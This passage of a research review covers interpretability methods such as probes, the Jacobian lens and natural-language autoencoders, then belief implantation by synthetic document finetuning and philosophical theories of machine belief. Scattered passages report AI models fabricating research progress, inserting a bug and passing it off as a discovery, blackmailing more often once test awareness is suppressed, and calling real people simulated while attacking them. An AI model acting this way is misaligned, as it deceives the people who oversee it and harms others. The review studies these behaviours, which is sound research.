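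*What's the plan?* (2026) tested a simpler method on 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To get a direction for a rhyme, the researchers took the average activations for lines with that rhyme and subtracted the average for lines with a different one. Adding this direction could change the rhyme a model later produced. They found similar planning when models answered questions. A model that is going to answer "elephant" must first write "an", and editing the planned answer could change such earlier words too. These experiments show that models prepare for later words, but choosing a rhyme doesn't require a model of how actions change an environment.

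### A chess network that finds the right move and plays another

Leela Chess Zero, a chess program, normally uses a neural network to guide a search through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed the search and asked whether the network looked ahead by itself. In one of their puzzles, White gives up a knight on the square g6, Black must capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. A network that looks ahead should use information about h4 when it chooses the knight move.

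On puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't, a probe identified the destination of the third move, like h4 here, with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random weights. The researchers then replaced the activations for one square at a time with those from a board with a small change to its pieces. In the most affected layer, patching the third move's destination had an average effect equivalent to reducing the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Excluding the first move's destination and the altered square, patching the most important other square was equivalent to a drop from 50% to only about 37%.

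These edits show that Leela needed the information, but unlike the Sokoban edits, they did not make it follow a plan the researchers had chosen. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later found that the network could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and consider several lines of play, though this varied greatly with the position.

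An agent can look ahead correctly and still choose the wrong move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, passed the activations from each of Leela's layers directly to the part of the network that chooses a move. This showed what Leela would have played if the later layers had added nothing. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer's activations produced the winning move, but the network's final output was a different move. A probe could still read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, and disrupting the look-ahead made the winning move less likely, so the look-ahead seemed to be working.

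Most of these puzzles required a sacrifice, and Leela usually played a quiet move instead. The network also estimates who will win from a given position, and in 97.0% of the puzzles it rated the position after the winning move above the one after the move it chose. An observer might conclude from the moves alone that Leela had missed the winning line, but would predict the wrong move from the look-ahead alone.

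Sandmann and colleagues traced the problem to a preference for safe play that grows stronger in the later layers. When they edited the activations to make Leela give less weight to reducing its opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, the same edit produced 519 new solutions but made Leela fail 129 puzzles it had solved before, so the preference for safe play sometimes helps.

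## Translating a language model's internal states into words

A probe detects only what a researcher trained it to detect. A probe trained to detect which room the robot is in will not reveal that the model also represents the building as simulated. To find that, a researcher would have to think of the possibility, collect examples of it and train another probe. Other methods output words or sentences, so they can reveal things researchers did not think to look for.

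A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that rewrites an activation vector h as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ.

Each direction d is a feature, each number f is the strength of that feature, and b is a constant vector. Training makes the sum as close to h as possible while penalising the use of many features at once, so most f's are zero for any one input. Nobody chooses the features in advance. After training, a person or another language model looks at the texts where a feature is most active and writes a label for it, such as "charging a battery".

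Suppose the features labelled "charger", "store" and "office" are all active while a model steers the robot. The model may represent the charger as being in the store, or as being in the office, or it may represent the user as wrongly thinking the charger is in the office. Unless some feature stands for the whole combination, the list of active features is the same in all three cases. Recording what a system believes and wants, which the philosopher David Chalmers calls *thought logging*, would need complete propositions, such as "the charger is in the store".

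### Words a model is poised to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the *Jacobian lens*, which measures how a small change to the activations at one layer would affect the model's output, either immediately or later in the text. The method needs no labels because its results are tokens from the model's own vocabulary.

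A change to the vector h at some layer alters the last layer's vectors at the same position and at later ones. A matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, describes these effects. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, averaged it over many positions in a thousand texts to get one matrix J for each layer. To read a vector h, they calculate

scores = W norm(Jh),

where norm is the usual rescaling and W is the matrix the model itself uses to turn its last layer into a score for every token. The tokens with the highest scores are the ones that h disposes the model to say.

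Averaging separates a concept from its use in one context. Suppose a direction makes "spider" more likely in many kinds of text, but makes "eight" more likely only when someone has asked about legs. The average will mostly reflect "spider". An older method, the *logit lens*, leaves out J and works well near the end of a network but is less reliable in earlier layers.

The lens also gives a direction for each token, which researchers can use to edit activations. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers the lens showed "spider", which is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the "spider" direction for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this on 50 questions with an unstated middle step, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The answer changed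 to match the replacement 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Swapping "spider" for "ant" took effect about 17% earlier than swapping "8" for "6", which suggests that the model identifies the animal first and then uses it to find the number of legs. If the "spider" direction changed the answer directly, by containing a little of "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

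One edit can also change several related answers. After researchers swapped "France" for "China", the model answered questions about France's capital, language and continent with China's. A lookup table with a separate entry for each question would not behave like this. But in a wider test with countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps produced the matching answer. Doubling the strength of the edit raised this to 101. Most failures occurred when the original concept had barely registered on the lens. The model may represent those concepts in directions that don't line up with any single token.

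### What the lens leaves out

Gurnee and colleagues use *J-space* to mean the vectors that can be built from a few of these token directions. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activations. To test whether the rest matters for reasoning, they represented each unspoken middle step in a different way, as the average of the activations over prompts that implied it. They then split each average into the part inside the J-space and the remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer in 61% of cases. Swapping the much larger remainder changed it in 28%, and in only 6% when they held the J-space part fixed.

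Other tasks don't depend on the J-space. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French".

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Continues in Spanish | Continues in Spanish |
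| Say whether the passage switches language, after the researchers inserted a French sentence | Yes | Yes |

The model evidently has information about the language that the swap doesn't affect. In another test, it tracked the number of characters in each line so that it could break lines correctly, but no numbers appeared on the lens until someone asked for the count. If a word is missing from the lens, the model may still have the information and act on it. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised form of misbehaviour might likewise never appear on the lens.

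### Reading and editing a model's view of its situation

The lens can show how a model judges its sources. An auditor gave Claude Opus 4.5 fabricated search results alleging that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them and instead reported research progress that it had made up, without mentioning any suspicion about the search results. But while it was reading the results, the lens showed "fake", "fraud" and "injection", which suggests that it took them for a prompt injection.

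Gurnee and colleagues also revisited the scenario in which a model can blackmail an executive. Anthropic's 2025 study had not controlled whether the model believed the situation was real, and the new study came closer to doing so. As Sonnet 4.5 read the prompt, "fake" and "fictional" appeared on the lens. The researchers removed the directions for these and similar words, such as "simulation" and "testing". The model then wrote that it was being tested in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from 0.

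This is evidence that recognising the test was one cause of the good behaviour. There were other causes, because the model still refused on ethical grounds in most of the edited runs. Removing the idea of a test is also not quite the same as making the model believe that the executive is real. An edit that suppresses words like "experiment" could also disturb other reasoning.

### Access and experience

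The study's title refers to *global workspace theory*, which holds that the brain has many specialised processes working in parallel and a workspace of limited capacity that makes selected information available to all of them. Information in the workspace can be reported and used in reasoning. Philosophers call this availability *access consciousness* and distinguish it from *phenomenal consciousness*, which a state has if there is something it is like to be in it. Gurnee and colleagues claim that language models have something that works like access consciousness, and take no position on whether the models are phenomenally conscious.

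Many readers missed the distinction, according to *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI* (Bergmann, 2026). The wording of Anthropic's paper may have added to the confusion. *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (Axios, 2026) notes that the paper uses the word "conscious" more than 200 times.

Anthropic published three invited replies as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory, hold that being conscious of something is the same as having it in the workspace. They therefore take the functional evidence to bear directly on consciousness, though they stress that Claude has no body, no lasting memory of events and none of the self-sustaining activity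 of a brain.

Patrick Butlin and three co-authors are less sure even of the functional claim. They accept that some representations are available for report and reasoning, but say these might become available through many separate mechanisms instead of one workspace. They also point out that the lens picks out directions by their effect on later output, which makes the directions' wide influence inside the network less surprising. They remain highly uncertain about experience, because it may require something that access doesn't provide, such as living cells or a body to regulate.

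Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reproduced the core results on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. He also considers a simpler explanation for how a model answers questions such as "the capital of the country that makes champagne". It might combine a general "Frenchness" with "capital city" to reach Paris, without first identifying the country as France. The difference in depth is evidence against this explanation for Claude, but on some of the Qwen prompts, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the middle step. Nanda expects the lens to miss some concepts and produce many false positives, so he recommends using it mainly to generate hypotheses to test by other means.

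### Descriptions in sentences

Like a sparse autoencoder, even an accurate lens returns only a list. The list may include "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they are related. To get sentences, researchers can insert an activation vector into a language model's prompt and train that model to answer questions about it, such as where the charger is according to the robot's controller. Another approach, the *natural-language autoencoder*, trains one network to describe the vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from that description. Training rewards a close match between the original and rebuilt vectors, so nobody has to supply correct descriptions. Anthropic has released networks that write these descriptions for several open models, including Llama 3.3 70B, according to a comment in the forum thread *Natural Language Autoencoders* (instagraham, 2026).

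Gurnee and colleagues note that such systems can express relations the lens can't, but take much more compute to run and may *confabulate*, producing details with no basis in the activations. A describer is a language model, and it is good at writing what is usually true. Suppose the robot's battery is low in 90% of transcripts. A describer that always writes "the battery is low" will be right 90% of the time, even if the activations contain nothing about the battery. If a trained describer is right 92% of the time, Garg's adjustment for probes gives it a score of (0.92 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90) = 0.2, assuming that perfect accuracy is possible.

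Rebuilding the vector doesn't fully solve this problem. If an invented detail doesn't affect how well the second network does, training doesn't discourage it. A better test is to collect vectors from cases where the usual guess is wrong, such as trips with a full battery, and check whether the description changes. Researchers can also edit the activations and see whether the agent's behaviour changes as the description implies.

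### A true answer inside a false one

In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) used the Jacobian lens on Minerva-7B, a model trained on equal amounts of Italian and English text, plus some code. They put a falsehood about each of 25 facts into five kinds of prompt. Some prompts asserted the falsehood and then asked for the truth. Others took it for granted while asking about something else, as in "how many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?"

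The model accepted 18 of the 25 falsehoods when the question took them for granted, but only one to four in each of the other versions. This gave the method 29 errors to examine. In 25 of them, the true answer ranked among the top ten tokens in at least one of layers 19 to 29 (of 32), even though the output repeated the falsehood. The true answer ranked first in only five of the errors.

Davide and Collovà conclude that the model knew the truth and suppressed it. But "Paris" might rank highly just because the question contains "capital of France". For a question about the Mona Lisa, the lens showed several painters in an early layer, so a name can appear on the list without being the one the model accepts. The study gives no false-positive rate for the lens. It would help to know how often an equally familiar wrong answer, such as another European capital, reaches the top ten.

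The edits provide stronger evidence. Removing the direction for the false answer corrected 11 of the 25 responses and made 3 worse, while removing a random direction corrected none. This suggests the true answer was often available to the model. Still, this edit works rather like banning a word. When Davide and Collovà removed the direction for the true answer from correct responses, the model produced phrases like "an Italian artist named Italian painter". With "London" banned, the model might say "Paris" because it is the next most likely name, whether or not it had represented the original claim as false.

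Davide and Collovà also trained a linear probe to tell true premises from false ones, like the truth probes described earlier. At its best layer, it detected 18 of the 29 errors, but it also flagged 4 of 20 prompts that contained no falsehood. Removing the probe's direction corrected none of the errors. They take this as proof that a readable representation need not control the output. The principle is sound, but the probe worked best at layer 10 and they removed its direction only in layers 19 to 29, by which point the model may already have used the information.

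### What written reasoning reveals

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which might seem to make these methods unnecessary. The written steps do help the models reach their answers. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the strongest J-space directions from Sonnet 4.5, its performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. Presumably the text stored intermediate results that the model would otherwise have had to keep in its activations.

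A model's written reasoning can leave out what decided its answer. Bergmann describes earlier Anthropic research in which models used a hint to answer multiple-choice questions and often didn't mention it in their reasoning. In a more recent case, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The word "panic" appeared on the lens as the model changed its plan, and "fake" appeared before it had written any word that suggested deception.

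A model's written statements about its situation can also be wrong or convenient, as when Claude Mythos 5 described real people as simulated while it attacked them. Written reasoning is most informative when a task is too long for the model to complete without it, because the written steps must then contain much of the information the model is using. A remark that the situation is "only a test" may not reflect what the model is using, since the model can usually finish the task whether or not the remark is true.

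## Implanting a false belief to see what follows from it

A researcher can also test what a model uses by giving it a new claim and checking what else changes. Suppose a language model steers the four-room robot and is convinced that a new door joins the kitchen to the store. If this belief is part of a world model, it should change conclusions that don't mention the door. The shortest route from the kitchen to the charger becomes one move instead of three. With wheels that slip one time in ten, the average falls from 3.3 moves to 1.1. If each move takes a minute, the model's estimate of how many such trips fit in an hour should rise from 18 to 54. A model that had only learned to say "there is a door" might still answer 18.

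False claims suit this test because a model could have learned the consequences of a true one separately, from text that stated them.

### Three ways to implant a fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared three methods, mostly on the language model Llama 3.3 70B. The simplest is prompting, which does not change the model's weights. A language model wrote 20 persuasive prompts for each false fact, and the researchers used the one that worked best.

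The second method uses a program called AlphaEdit to edit the weights directly. AlphaEdit looks for a layer that seems to hold a fact, then changes the weights there so that the activations for a subject, such as the best temperature for baking a cake, lead to 450°F instead of 350°F. It restricts the change to directions that should barely affect other facts. Each edit links one subject to one answer, so the researchers had to split a complicated story into many single sentences.

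The third method, *synthetic document finetuning*, trains the model on invented documents that take the fact for granted.

1. Write several paragraphs describing a world in which the fact is true, including its background and some of its consequences.
2. Have a language model list kinds of document that could mention the fact, such as news articles and textbooks, then think of ideas for each kind, write the documents and revise them.
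3. Put a marker at the start of each document, and mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages.
4. Train the model further to predict the next token in this mixture.

Without the marker and the web pages, models tend to mention the fact in answers to loosely related questions. The main experiments used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens for each fact, which cost roughly $80 to generate. Researchers now use the method regularly, and *practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* describes Apollo Research's experience with it.

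### How deeply the facts took hold

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 facts, one at a time. The facts fell into four groups.

| Kind of fact | Example | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |
| Event before the training data ends | Kansas voters removed abortion protections in August 2022 | Reports of the event |
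| Subtle | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Specialist knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

The paper defines *belief depth* by three measures: whether the model uses the implanted fact when reasoning about distantly related topics, whether it keeps to the fact when challenged, and whether its activations represent the fact like real knowledge.

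For the first measure, Slocum and colleagues gave the models tasks that never mentioned the fact. A model with the false baking temperature might have to write code for a smart oven or, in one of their examples, estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Prompted models and models trained on documents usually gave answers that fitted the false fact, though less often for egregious facts. Models with edited weights mostly did not.

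False beliefs implanted by training on documents held up better under challenge than those implanted by prompting or by editing weights. In reality, Kansas voters rejected the amendment, with 59% against. The researchers told each model that someone had just trained it on something false and that it should answer from common sense. The prompted model and the model with edited weights then said that the amendment had failed, but the model trained on documents still said that it had passed by 52% to 48%. Models trained on documents also tended to keep the false belief through a four-turn debate with another language model.

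Longer reasoning made little difference. Qwen3-32B, a model designed to reason before answering, switched between the implanted belief and the true one partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. Switches were rare in both directions, so this may reflect how the model reasons more than the implanted facts themselves.

Whether a model keeps a claim when challenged is an ambiguous measure of belief, because a model could repeat a memorised slogan throughout a debate, and it should give up even a sincere belief when shown good evidence. When a search tool returned the true account, models trained on documents often gave up the false one. But for most kinds of fact, a search result with the false account moved the original model about as far toward the false one.

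For the third measure, the researchers applied truth probes trained on ordinary statements. The probes usually classified the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false, except when the implanted claim was among the most egregious. The same was true for prompted models, even though those models often dropped the claim when challenged, so passing this test is weak evidence of a lasting belief.

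In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones together in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained probes to separate true claims from implanted falsehoods, and tested each probe on a topic it had not seen. The probes caught most of the falsehoods, but among those implanted with documents, they missed all the ones about events after the end of the training data and three of the five about earlier events.

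Even when a probe can pick out a falsehood, the model may not represent it as false. One of these probes relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for things being normal. The invented documents used words like "unexpected" far more often than web pages do, so the probe may have been detecting the documents' style.

### Why the least plausible facts fail

The implant worked better on most measures when the original model had assigned the false answer a higher probability before training, with an R² near 0.6. Training on more documents also helped. Between 2,000 and 10,000 documents were enough to implant plausible facts, while results for egregious ones kept improving with more.

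A model trained to believe in inverse-cube gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to find the errors in a text that stated it. This is likely because the claim has so many consequences. Planets could not keep stable orbits under an inverse-cube law, so a consistent world would need a different astronomy, and training on the documents can't replace everything the model has learned about the subject. The model apparently kept both laws and used one or the other depending on how the request was worded.

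### One false fact in an estimate

One subtle falsehood was that a fictional Dr. Elena Marconi discovered in 2018 that traders unconsciously set prices at ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. Slocum and colleagues asked models to estimate the yearly tuition revenue of graduate programmes in the north-eastern United States that combine psychology with quantitative finance. If the discovery were real, more students might want such a degree.

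| | Trained on documents | Prompted | Edited weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmes | 14 | 23 | 17 |
| Students per programme | 68 | 20 | 25 |
| Tuition per student | $64,350 | $50,000 | $55,000 |
| Product of the three | $61.3 million | $23.0 million | $23.4 million |
| Final estimate | $66.0 million | $23.0 million | $23.4 million |
| Mentions the false discovery | Yes | Yes | No |

The model trained on documents reduced its total to 87% to allow for dropouts, then added $12.7 million from research partnerships, which isn't tuition. It gave the discovery as a reason for the growth of these programmes.

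The false belief may not be why the estimate was nearly three times as high. The model's answer included no reasoning that led from the discovery to 68 students per programme. The prompted model's answer also cited the discovery, yet its estimate was almost the same as that of the model that didn't use it. These are single answers, and estimates like this can vary a lot from one run to the next. To measure the effect of the belief, we would need many estimates from each model, including the original.

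The scoring has a related weakness. The language model that judged the estimates was told to look for specific details from the false story, and not to count a number just because it fit the expected direction. This guards against mistaking a lucky guess for belief. But a model could score well by mentioning Dr. Marconi while giving the same number as before. A model whose estimate had changed for the right reason might also get no credit if it left out those details.

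### Facts supplied in a prompt

Synthetic document finetuning needs a new training run for every set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train one model to treat any fact in a marked section of its prompt as its own knowledge. They generated documents about many false facts and put the relevant fact in the marked section before each document. The model was thus trained to follow a stated fact with text that took it for granted.

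They then tested the model on new facts. An answer counted as belief only if it used the fact and neither the answer nor the written reasoning named the prompt as the source. On simple questions, the rate for Qwen3-8B rose from 0.09 before training to 0.86 after training on 10,000 facts. When the prompt stated that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995, the model assumed the year was 2023 and calculated that the company was 28 years old.

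Events after the end of the training data were an exception. They had been among the easiest facts to implant with documents, but here the model often attributed them to the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger think this is because the model had no earlier knowledge of these events. It could discuss Apple's founding as something it already knew about, but the prompt was its only source for an event in 2026.

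The beliefs were also less robust than those from training on a single fact. After two rebuttals, the model still held the false fact in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. Further training that rewarded it for using facts without mentioning the prompt raised the 47% to 55%. But that reward was almost the same as the researchers' measure of belief, so the model may have learned only to stop mentioning the prompt. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on about 90% of the facts, but it acted on them without citing the prompt in at most 20% of cases.

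Sutradhar and Roger also used the Jacobian lens to count words such as "false" and "wrong" among the ten words it ranked highest for the model's activations. Just after a false fact in the marked section, the count averaged 0.534 for the original model. For the trained model it averaged 0.013, about the same as for true facts. When they moved false statements from the marked section to elsewhere in the prompt, the trained model's count rose from nearly zero to about 0.3. Placing a statement in the marked section therefore seems to suppress signs of doubt, perhaps because the trained model takes the section's contents as true or because it has learned not to check them.

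The researchers tried the method on the scenario in which a model can blackmail an executive. They used a 27B model that had also been trained not to mention the prompt. Giving it the "fact" that the situation was real made no clear difference. The model resorted to blackmail in 8 of 120 runs with the fact and 13 of 120 without it. Even a clear difference would not have shown whether the model believed the fact or was only going along with it, and the researchers don't claim that it believed facts of this kind.

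### Whether neighbouring beliefs shift

A consistent reasoner who becomes more confident of one claim should also change its confidence in related ones. Let R be the implanted claim and B a related claim. If R bears on B just as it did before, then

change in P(B) = change in P(R) × [P(B | R) − P(B | not R)].

*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* describes a small test of this with truth probes. The author trained two Llama-3 models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, on documents about three false facts. For each fact, the probes scored 20 related statements that should have become more probable. The table shows the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

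| Implanted claim | 3B: the claim | 3B: related statements | 8B: the claim | 8B: related statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False instructions for baking cakes | +0.53 | +0.27 | +0.38 | −0.02 |
| A new dwarf planet discovered in 2024 | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.09 | −0.06 |
| Mathematical results depend on location | +0.21 | +0.10 | +0.54 | +0.16 |

The claim about mathematics gives the clearest sign that an implanted belief spreads to related statements, because the scores for the negations of those statements also fell, by 0.22 in the smaller model and 0.26 in the larger. The smaller model's other shifts are harder to interpret because its scores for unrelated statements changed too.

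The lack of spread in the larger model isn't strong evidence against a connected world model either. One related statement was that schools had updated their science curricula. If the dwarf planet's discovery made this 5 percentage points more likely, a rise of 0.09 in the main claim should raise the curriculum statement by only 0.0045. A probe applied to 20 statements could not detect such a small change, and the author had not worked out how large the changes should be.

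Some of the spread is unwanted. In the larger model, the average gap between the scores of ordinary true and false statements fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78 after training on the false facts. It also fell to 0.75 after training on ordinary mathematics problems, so unfamiliar text may be part of the cause. Sutradhar and Roger found a related effect when they asked models whether invented things, such as a mineral called "orrenite", were real. The original model gave these an average probability of being real of 0.008, compared with 0.343 for models trained on documents about a single false fact and 0.116 for the model trained to accept facts from its prompt.

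### A revised picture or a set of habits

Some results are hard to explain as habits of speech. Slocum and colleagues trained only on English documents, but the models gave answers that fitted the false facts just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. The models also did more than pretend. A model told to pretend that a false fact was true did well on many of the tests, but often dropped the fact when a wrong answer would have harmed someone. When the false fact was subtle or concerned an event before the end of the training data, a model trained on documents was much more likely to keep it.

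Other results suggest that the model's picture of the world is only partly revised. In one of Sutradhar and Roger's conversations, a version of the open model OLMo wrote that Gates had founded Apple in 1995, but still wrote that a designer had drawn its logo in 1977 for "the original Apple Computer". They also report that most of their models trained on a single fact could not give a consistent account of a world in which it was true.

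The variety of the documents also matters, but its effect fits both interpretations. When Slocum and colleagues replaced the varied documents with 40,000 paraphrases of one description, the model did about as well on direct questions but much worse on indirect ones. Variety may force the network to connect the fact with its other knowledge, or it may give the network a wider set of habits by training it to mention the fact in more kinds of situations.

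*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that checking an implanted belief is much like checking any other belief in a language model, with the same worries about role-play and dependence on context. One advantage of an implanted belief is that the experimenter can control what information the training documents contain about its consequences.

That control allows a sharper test. A researcher could choose a false claim that, if true, would affect many quantities, and remove every mention of those quantities from the documents. Before training, the researcher would ask the original model to estimate each quantity, first supposing the claim is true and then supposing it is false. After training, the researcher would ask for the same estimates many times without mentioning the claim, and score only the numbers. A second model, trained on documents about the same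 people and topics but without the false claim, would show whether the subject matter alone had changed the estimates.

If the model's numbers moved to the values the original model gave when supposing the fact was true, and the second model's did not, the training would have changed the world model that the model uses to draw conclusions. If the model kept citing the fact but its numbers stayed the same, it would have learned only to cite the fact. A model that accepts the fact for the sake of a task could also pass, so this test would not settle whether the model believes it.

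## When it is right to say that a machine believes something

A language model that consistently uses an implanted fact behaves like a person who believes the fact, but also like one who is only going along with it for the sake of the task. Choosing between these descriptions takes a theory of belief as well as data. Belief is a *propositional attitude*, a mental state directed at a proposition, which is something that can be true or false. Wanting and supposing are also propositional attitudes. A robot could believe that the charger is in the store, want it to be there, or suppose that it is there in order to work out a route. Philosophers developed their theories of these states mainly for people, and they disagree about which facts determine what someone believes.

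### Interpreting a stranger

W. V. O. Quine imagined a translator who meets a speaker of an entirely unknown language. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* sets out the story in detail. A rabbit runs past and the speaker says "gavagai". The translator guesses "rabbit" and tests the guess by pointing at things and asking "gavagai?" The speaker agrees when there is a rabbit and disagrees when there is an owl. But a second translator, who suspects that the speaker thinks of parts instead of whole things, could translate the word as "undetached rabbit part". Every rabbit has undetached parts, so every answer fits both translations.

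The first translator might point to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. A yes seems to favour "rabbit", because the ear and the foot are different parts. But the question contains the speaker's word for "same", which also needs translating. If the second translator takes that word to mean "belongs to the same animal as", the yes fits "rabbit part" too. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right, which is a stronger claim than that the translators lack evidence.

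Reading a network can raise the same problem. Suppose a direction in a robot's network is active whenever the robot is in the kitchen. A researcher might translate it as "kitchen" or as "three moves from the charger", and could find out which is better by moving the charger. But no trip by the robot and no edit to its activations would distinguish "kitchen" from "undetached part of the kitchen", so picking the wrong one of those two would never make the researcher mispredict a move.

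Quine's student Donald Davidson extended the story into *radical interpretation*, which means working out a stranger's beliefs and the meanings of their words together from behaviour. If a German says "es regnet" under a clear sky, either the words don't mean that it is raining or the speaker is wrong about the weather, and the interpreter can't tell which from this observation alone. Davidson dealt with this through the *principle of charity*, the assumption that speakers are mostly right about obvious things. If Germans mostly say "es regnet" when it rains, the interpreter can work out what the words mean and then treat the exceptions as mistakes or lies.

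In *Radical interpretation*, Lewis (1974) gave the interpreter more evidence. His interpreter knows every physical fact about a man named Karl, including what happens in Karl's brain, and has to work out what Karl believes, desires and means. Under Lewis's principle of charity, the interpreter credits Karl with the beliefs we would have had with his evidence and training, including mistaken ones. A second principle requires that Karl's beliefs and desires together make sense of his actions.

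The two kinds of charity can lead to different interpretations when someone in 2026 uses a language model whose training text ends in 2024. An interpreter who only maximised the number of true beliefs would have a reason to say the model knows it is 2026. Lewis's interpreter would expect the model to believe it is 2024, as anyone with that history might.

Some principle of charity is unavoidable because, as Wilder points out in *Do LLMs have beliefs*, any behaviour makes sense if the interpreter may assume strange enough beliefs and preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann proved a formal version of this limit for inferring what an agent wants. But charity towards a machine is less secure than charity towards a person. *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (Lewis, 1983) concedes that the original problem was "unduly individualistic", because facts about others of the interpreted person's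 kind matter too. It isn't clear what a language model's kind is. It might be other copies of the same network, other networks, or the people whose text it learned from. A model's sentences resemble ours, but *Still no lie detector for LLMs* advises caution in interpreting them, because transformers differ fundamentally from people in structure and function.

### The thermostat

Daniel Dennett treated interpretation as a way to predict behaviour. Someone playing against a chess program can't follow its code, but can often predict its next move by assuming that it wants to win and can see the obvious threats. Dennett called this the *intentional stance*. On his view, to have beliefs is just to be a system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in enough detail.

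The computer scientist John McCarthy had applied a similar idea to a thermostat in 1979. He ascribed to it three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or all right, and one goal, that the room should be all right. With these, one can correctly predict when it will turn on the heating. McCarthy accepted that nobody needs beliefs to understand a thermostat, but he included it as the simplest case of a theory meant for more complicated machines, much as mathematicians count 0 and 1 as numbers although nobody needs arithmetic for sets that small. The philosopher John Searle thought the example refuted the theory, because a theory on which a piece of metal on the wall has beliefs must have left out what makes something a mind.

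Dennett replied that the thermostat's supposed beliefs are hardly about anything. With different connections, the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing in it is specifically about rooms or heat. If engineers added cameras, a floor plan and a record of who uses which room, fewer and fewer environments would fit all its states at once. This also limits Quine's problem in practice, because the added complexity rules out interpreting the states as being about tanks or trains, even if it never rules out interpreting them as being about an "undetached part of the room".

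*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70, but need not have beliefs or desires in the ordinary sense. Chalmers calls states like the thermostat's *generalised propositional attitudes*. A researcher can use them to explain a machine by its goals and its picture of the world without first deciding whether it has a mind. Chalmers thinks disputes about which of these states to call "beliefs" are at least partly verbal.

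A thermostat may do too little to count as a believer, but the machine in Ned Block's 1981 thought experiment, "Blockhead", can hold an intelligent conversation. It does so by searching a giant database of every possible exchange. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) explains that language models are not literally Blockheads, because they produce text that was not in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. Blockhead is still a problem for any theory of belief based on behaviour alone, because anyone who thinks it believes nothing has to consider how it works inside. The robot that looks up its opening bets in a table raises the same problem on a smaller scale.

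### Beliefs as inner representations

For representationalists such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, a system believes a proposition only if it has an internal state that represents the proposition and plays the right part in producing its behaviour. Millière and Buckner find that most theories of this type require the state to carry information about what it represents and the system to use that information. A probe tests the first condition, and an activation edit tests the second.

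Passing both tests doesn't show that the state can be wrong. Suppose a nerve cell in a frog fires at flies and occasionally at bees. We could say that it represents "fly" and is sometimes mistaken, or that it represents "fly or bee" and is always right. The usual solution is to ask what the cell is for. If frogs have the cell because it helped their ancestors catch flies, it represents flies, and firing at a bee is an error.

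In a network, training takes the place of evolution. Some philosophers object that training a network to predict text can only give its states the function of tracking text. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière reply that later training on human preferences also rewards factual accuracy, and so selects for states that track the world.

Once researchers have a theory of what a state is supposed to represent, they can test whether that state caused a particular mistake. Suppose a language model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. If its activations mark the subject as plural, and changing them to mark it as singular also corrects the verb, the model probably misrepresented the subject. The taxi network's detours were a similar case, because some failed rides succeeded when researchers added the taxi's true position to the network's activations.

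What a state represents may also depend on the machine's surroundings. Two identical robots in identical buildings could have the same activations, yet each would represent its own storeroom. Chalmers suggests giving the interpreter facts about the surroundings, or settling for a description that both robots share, such as "the room west of the office".

### Four conditions for a belief

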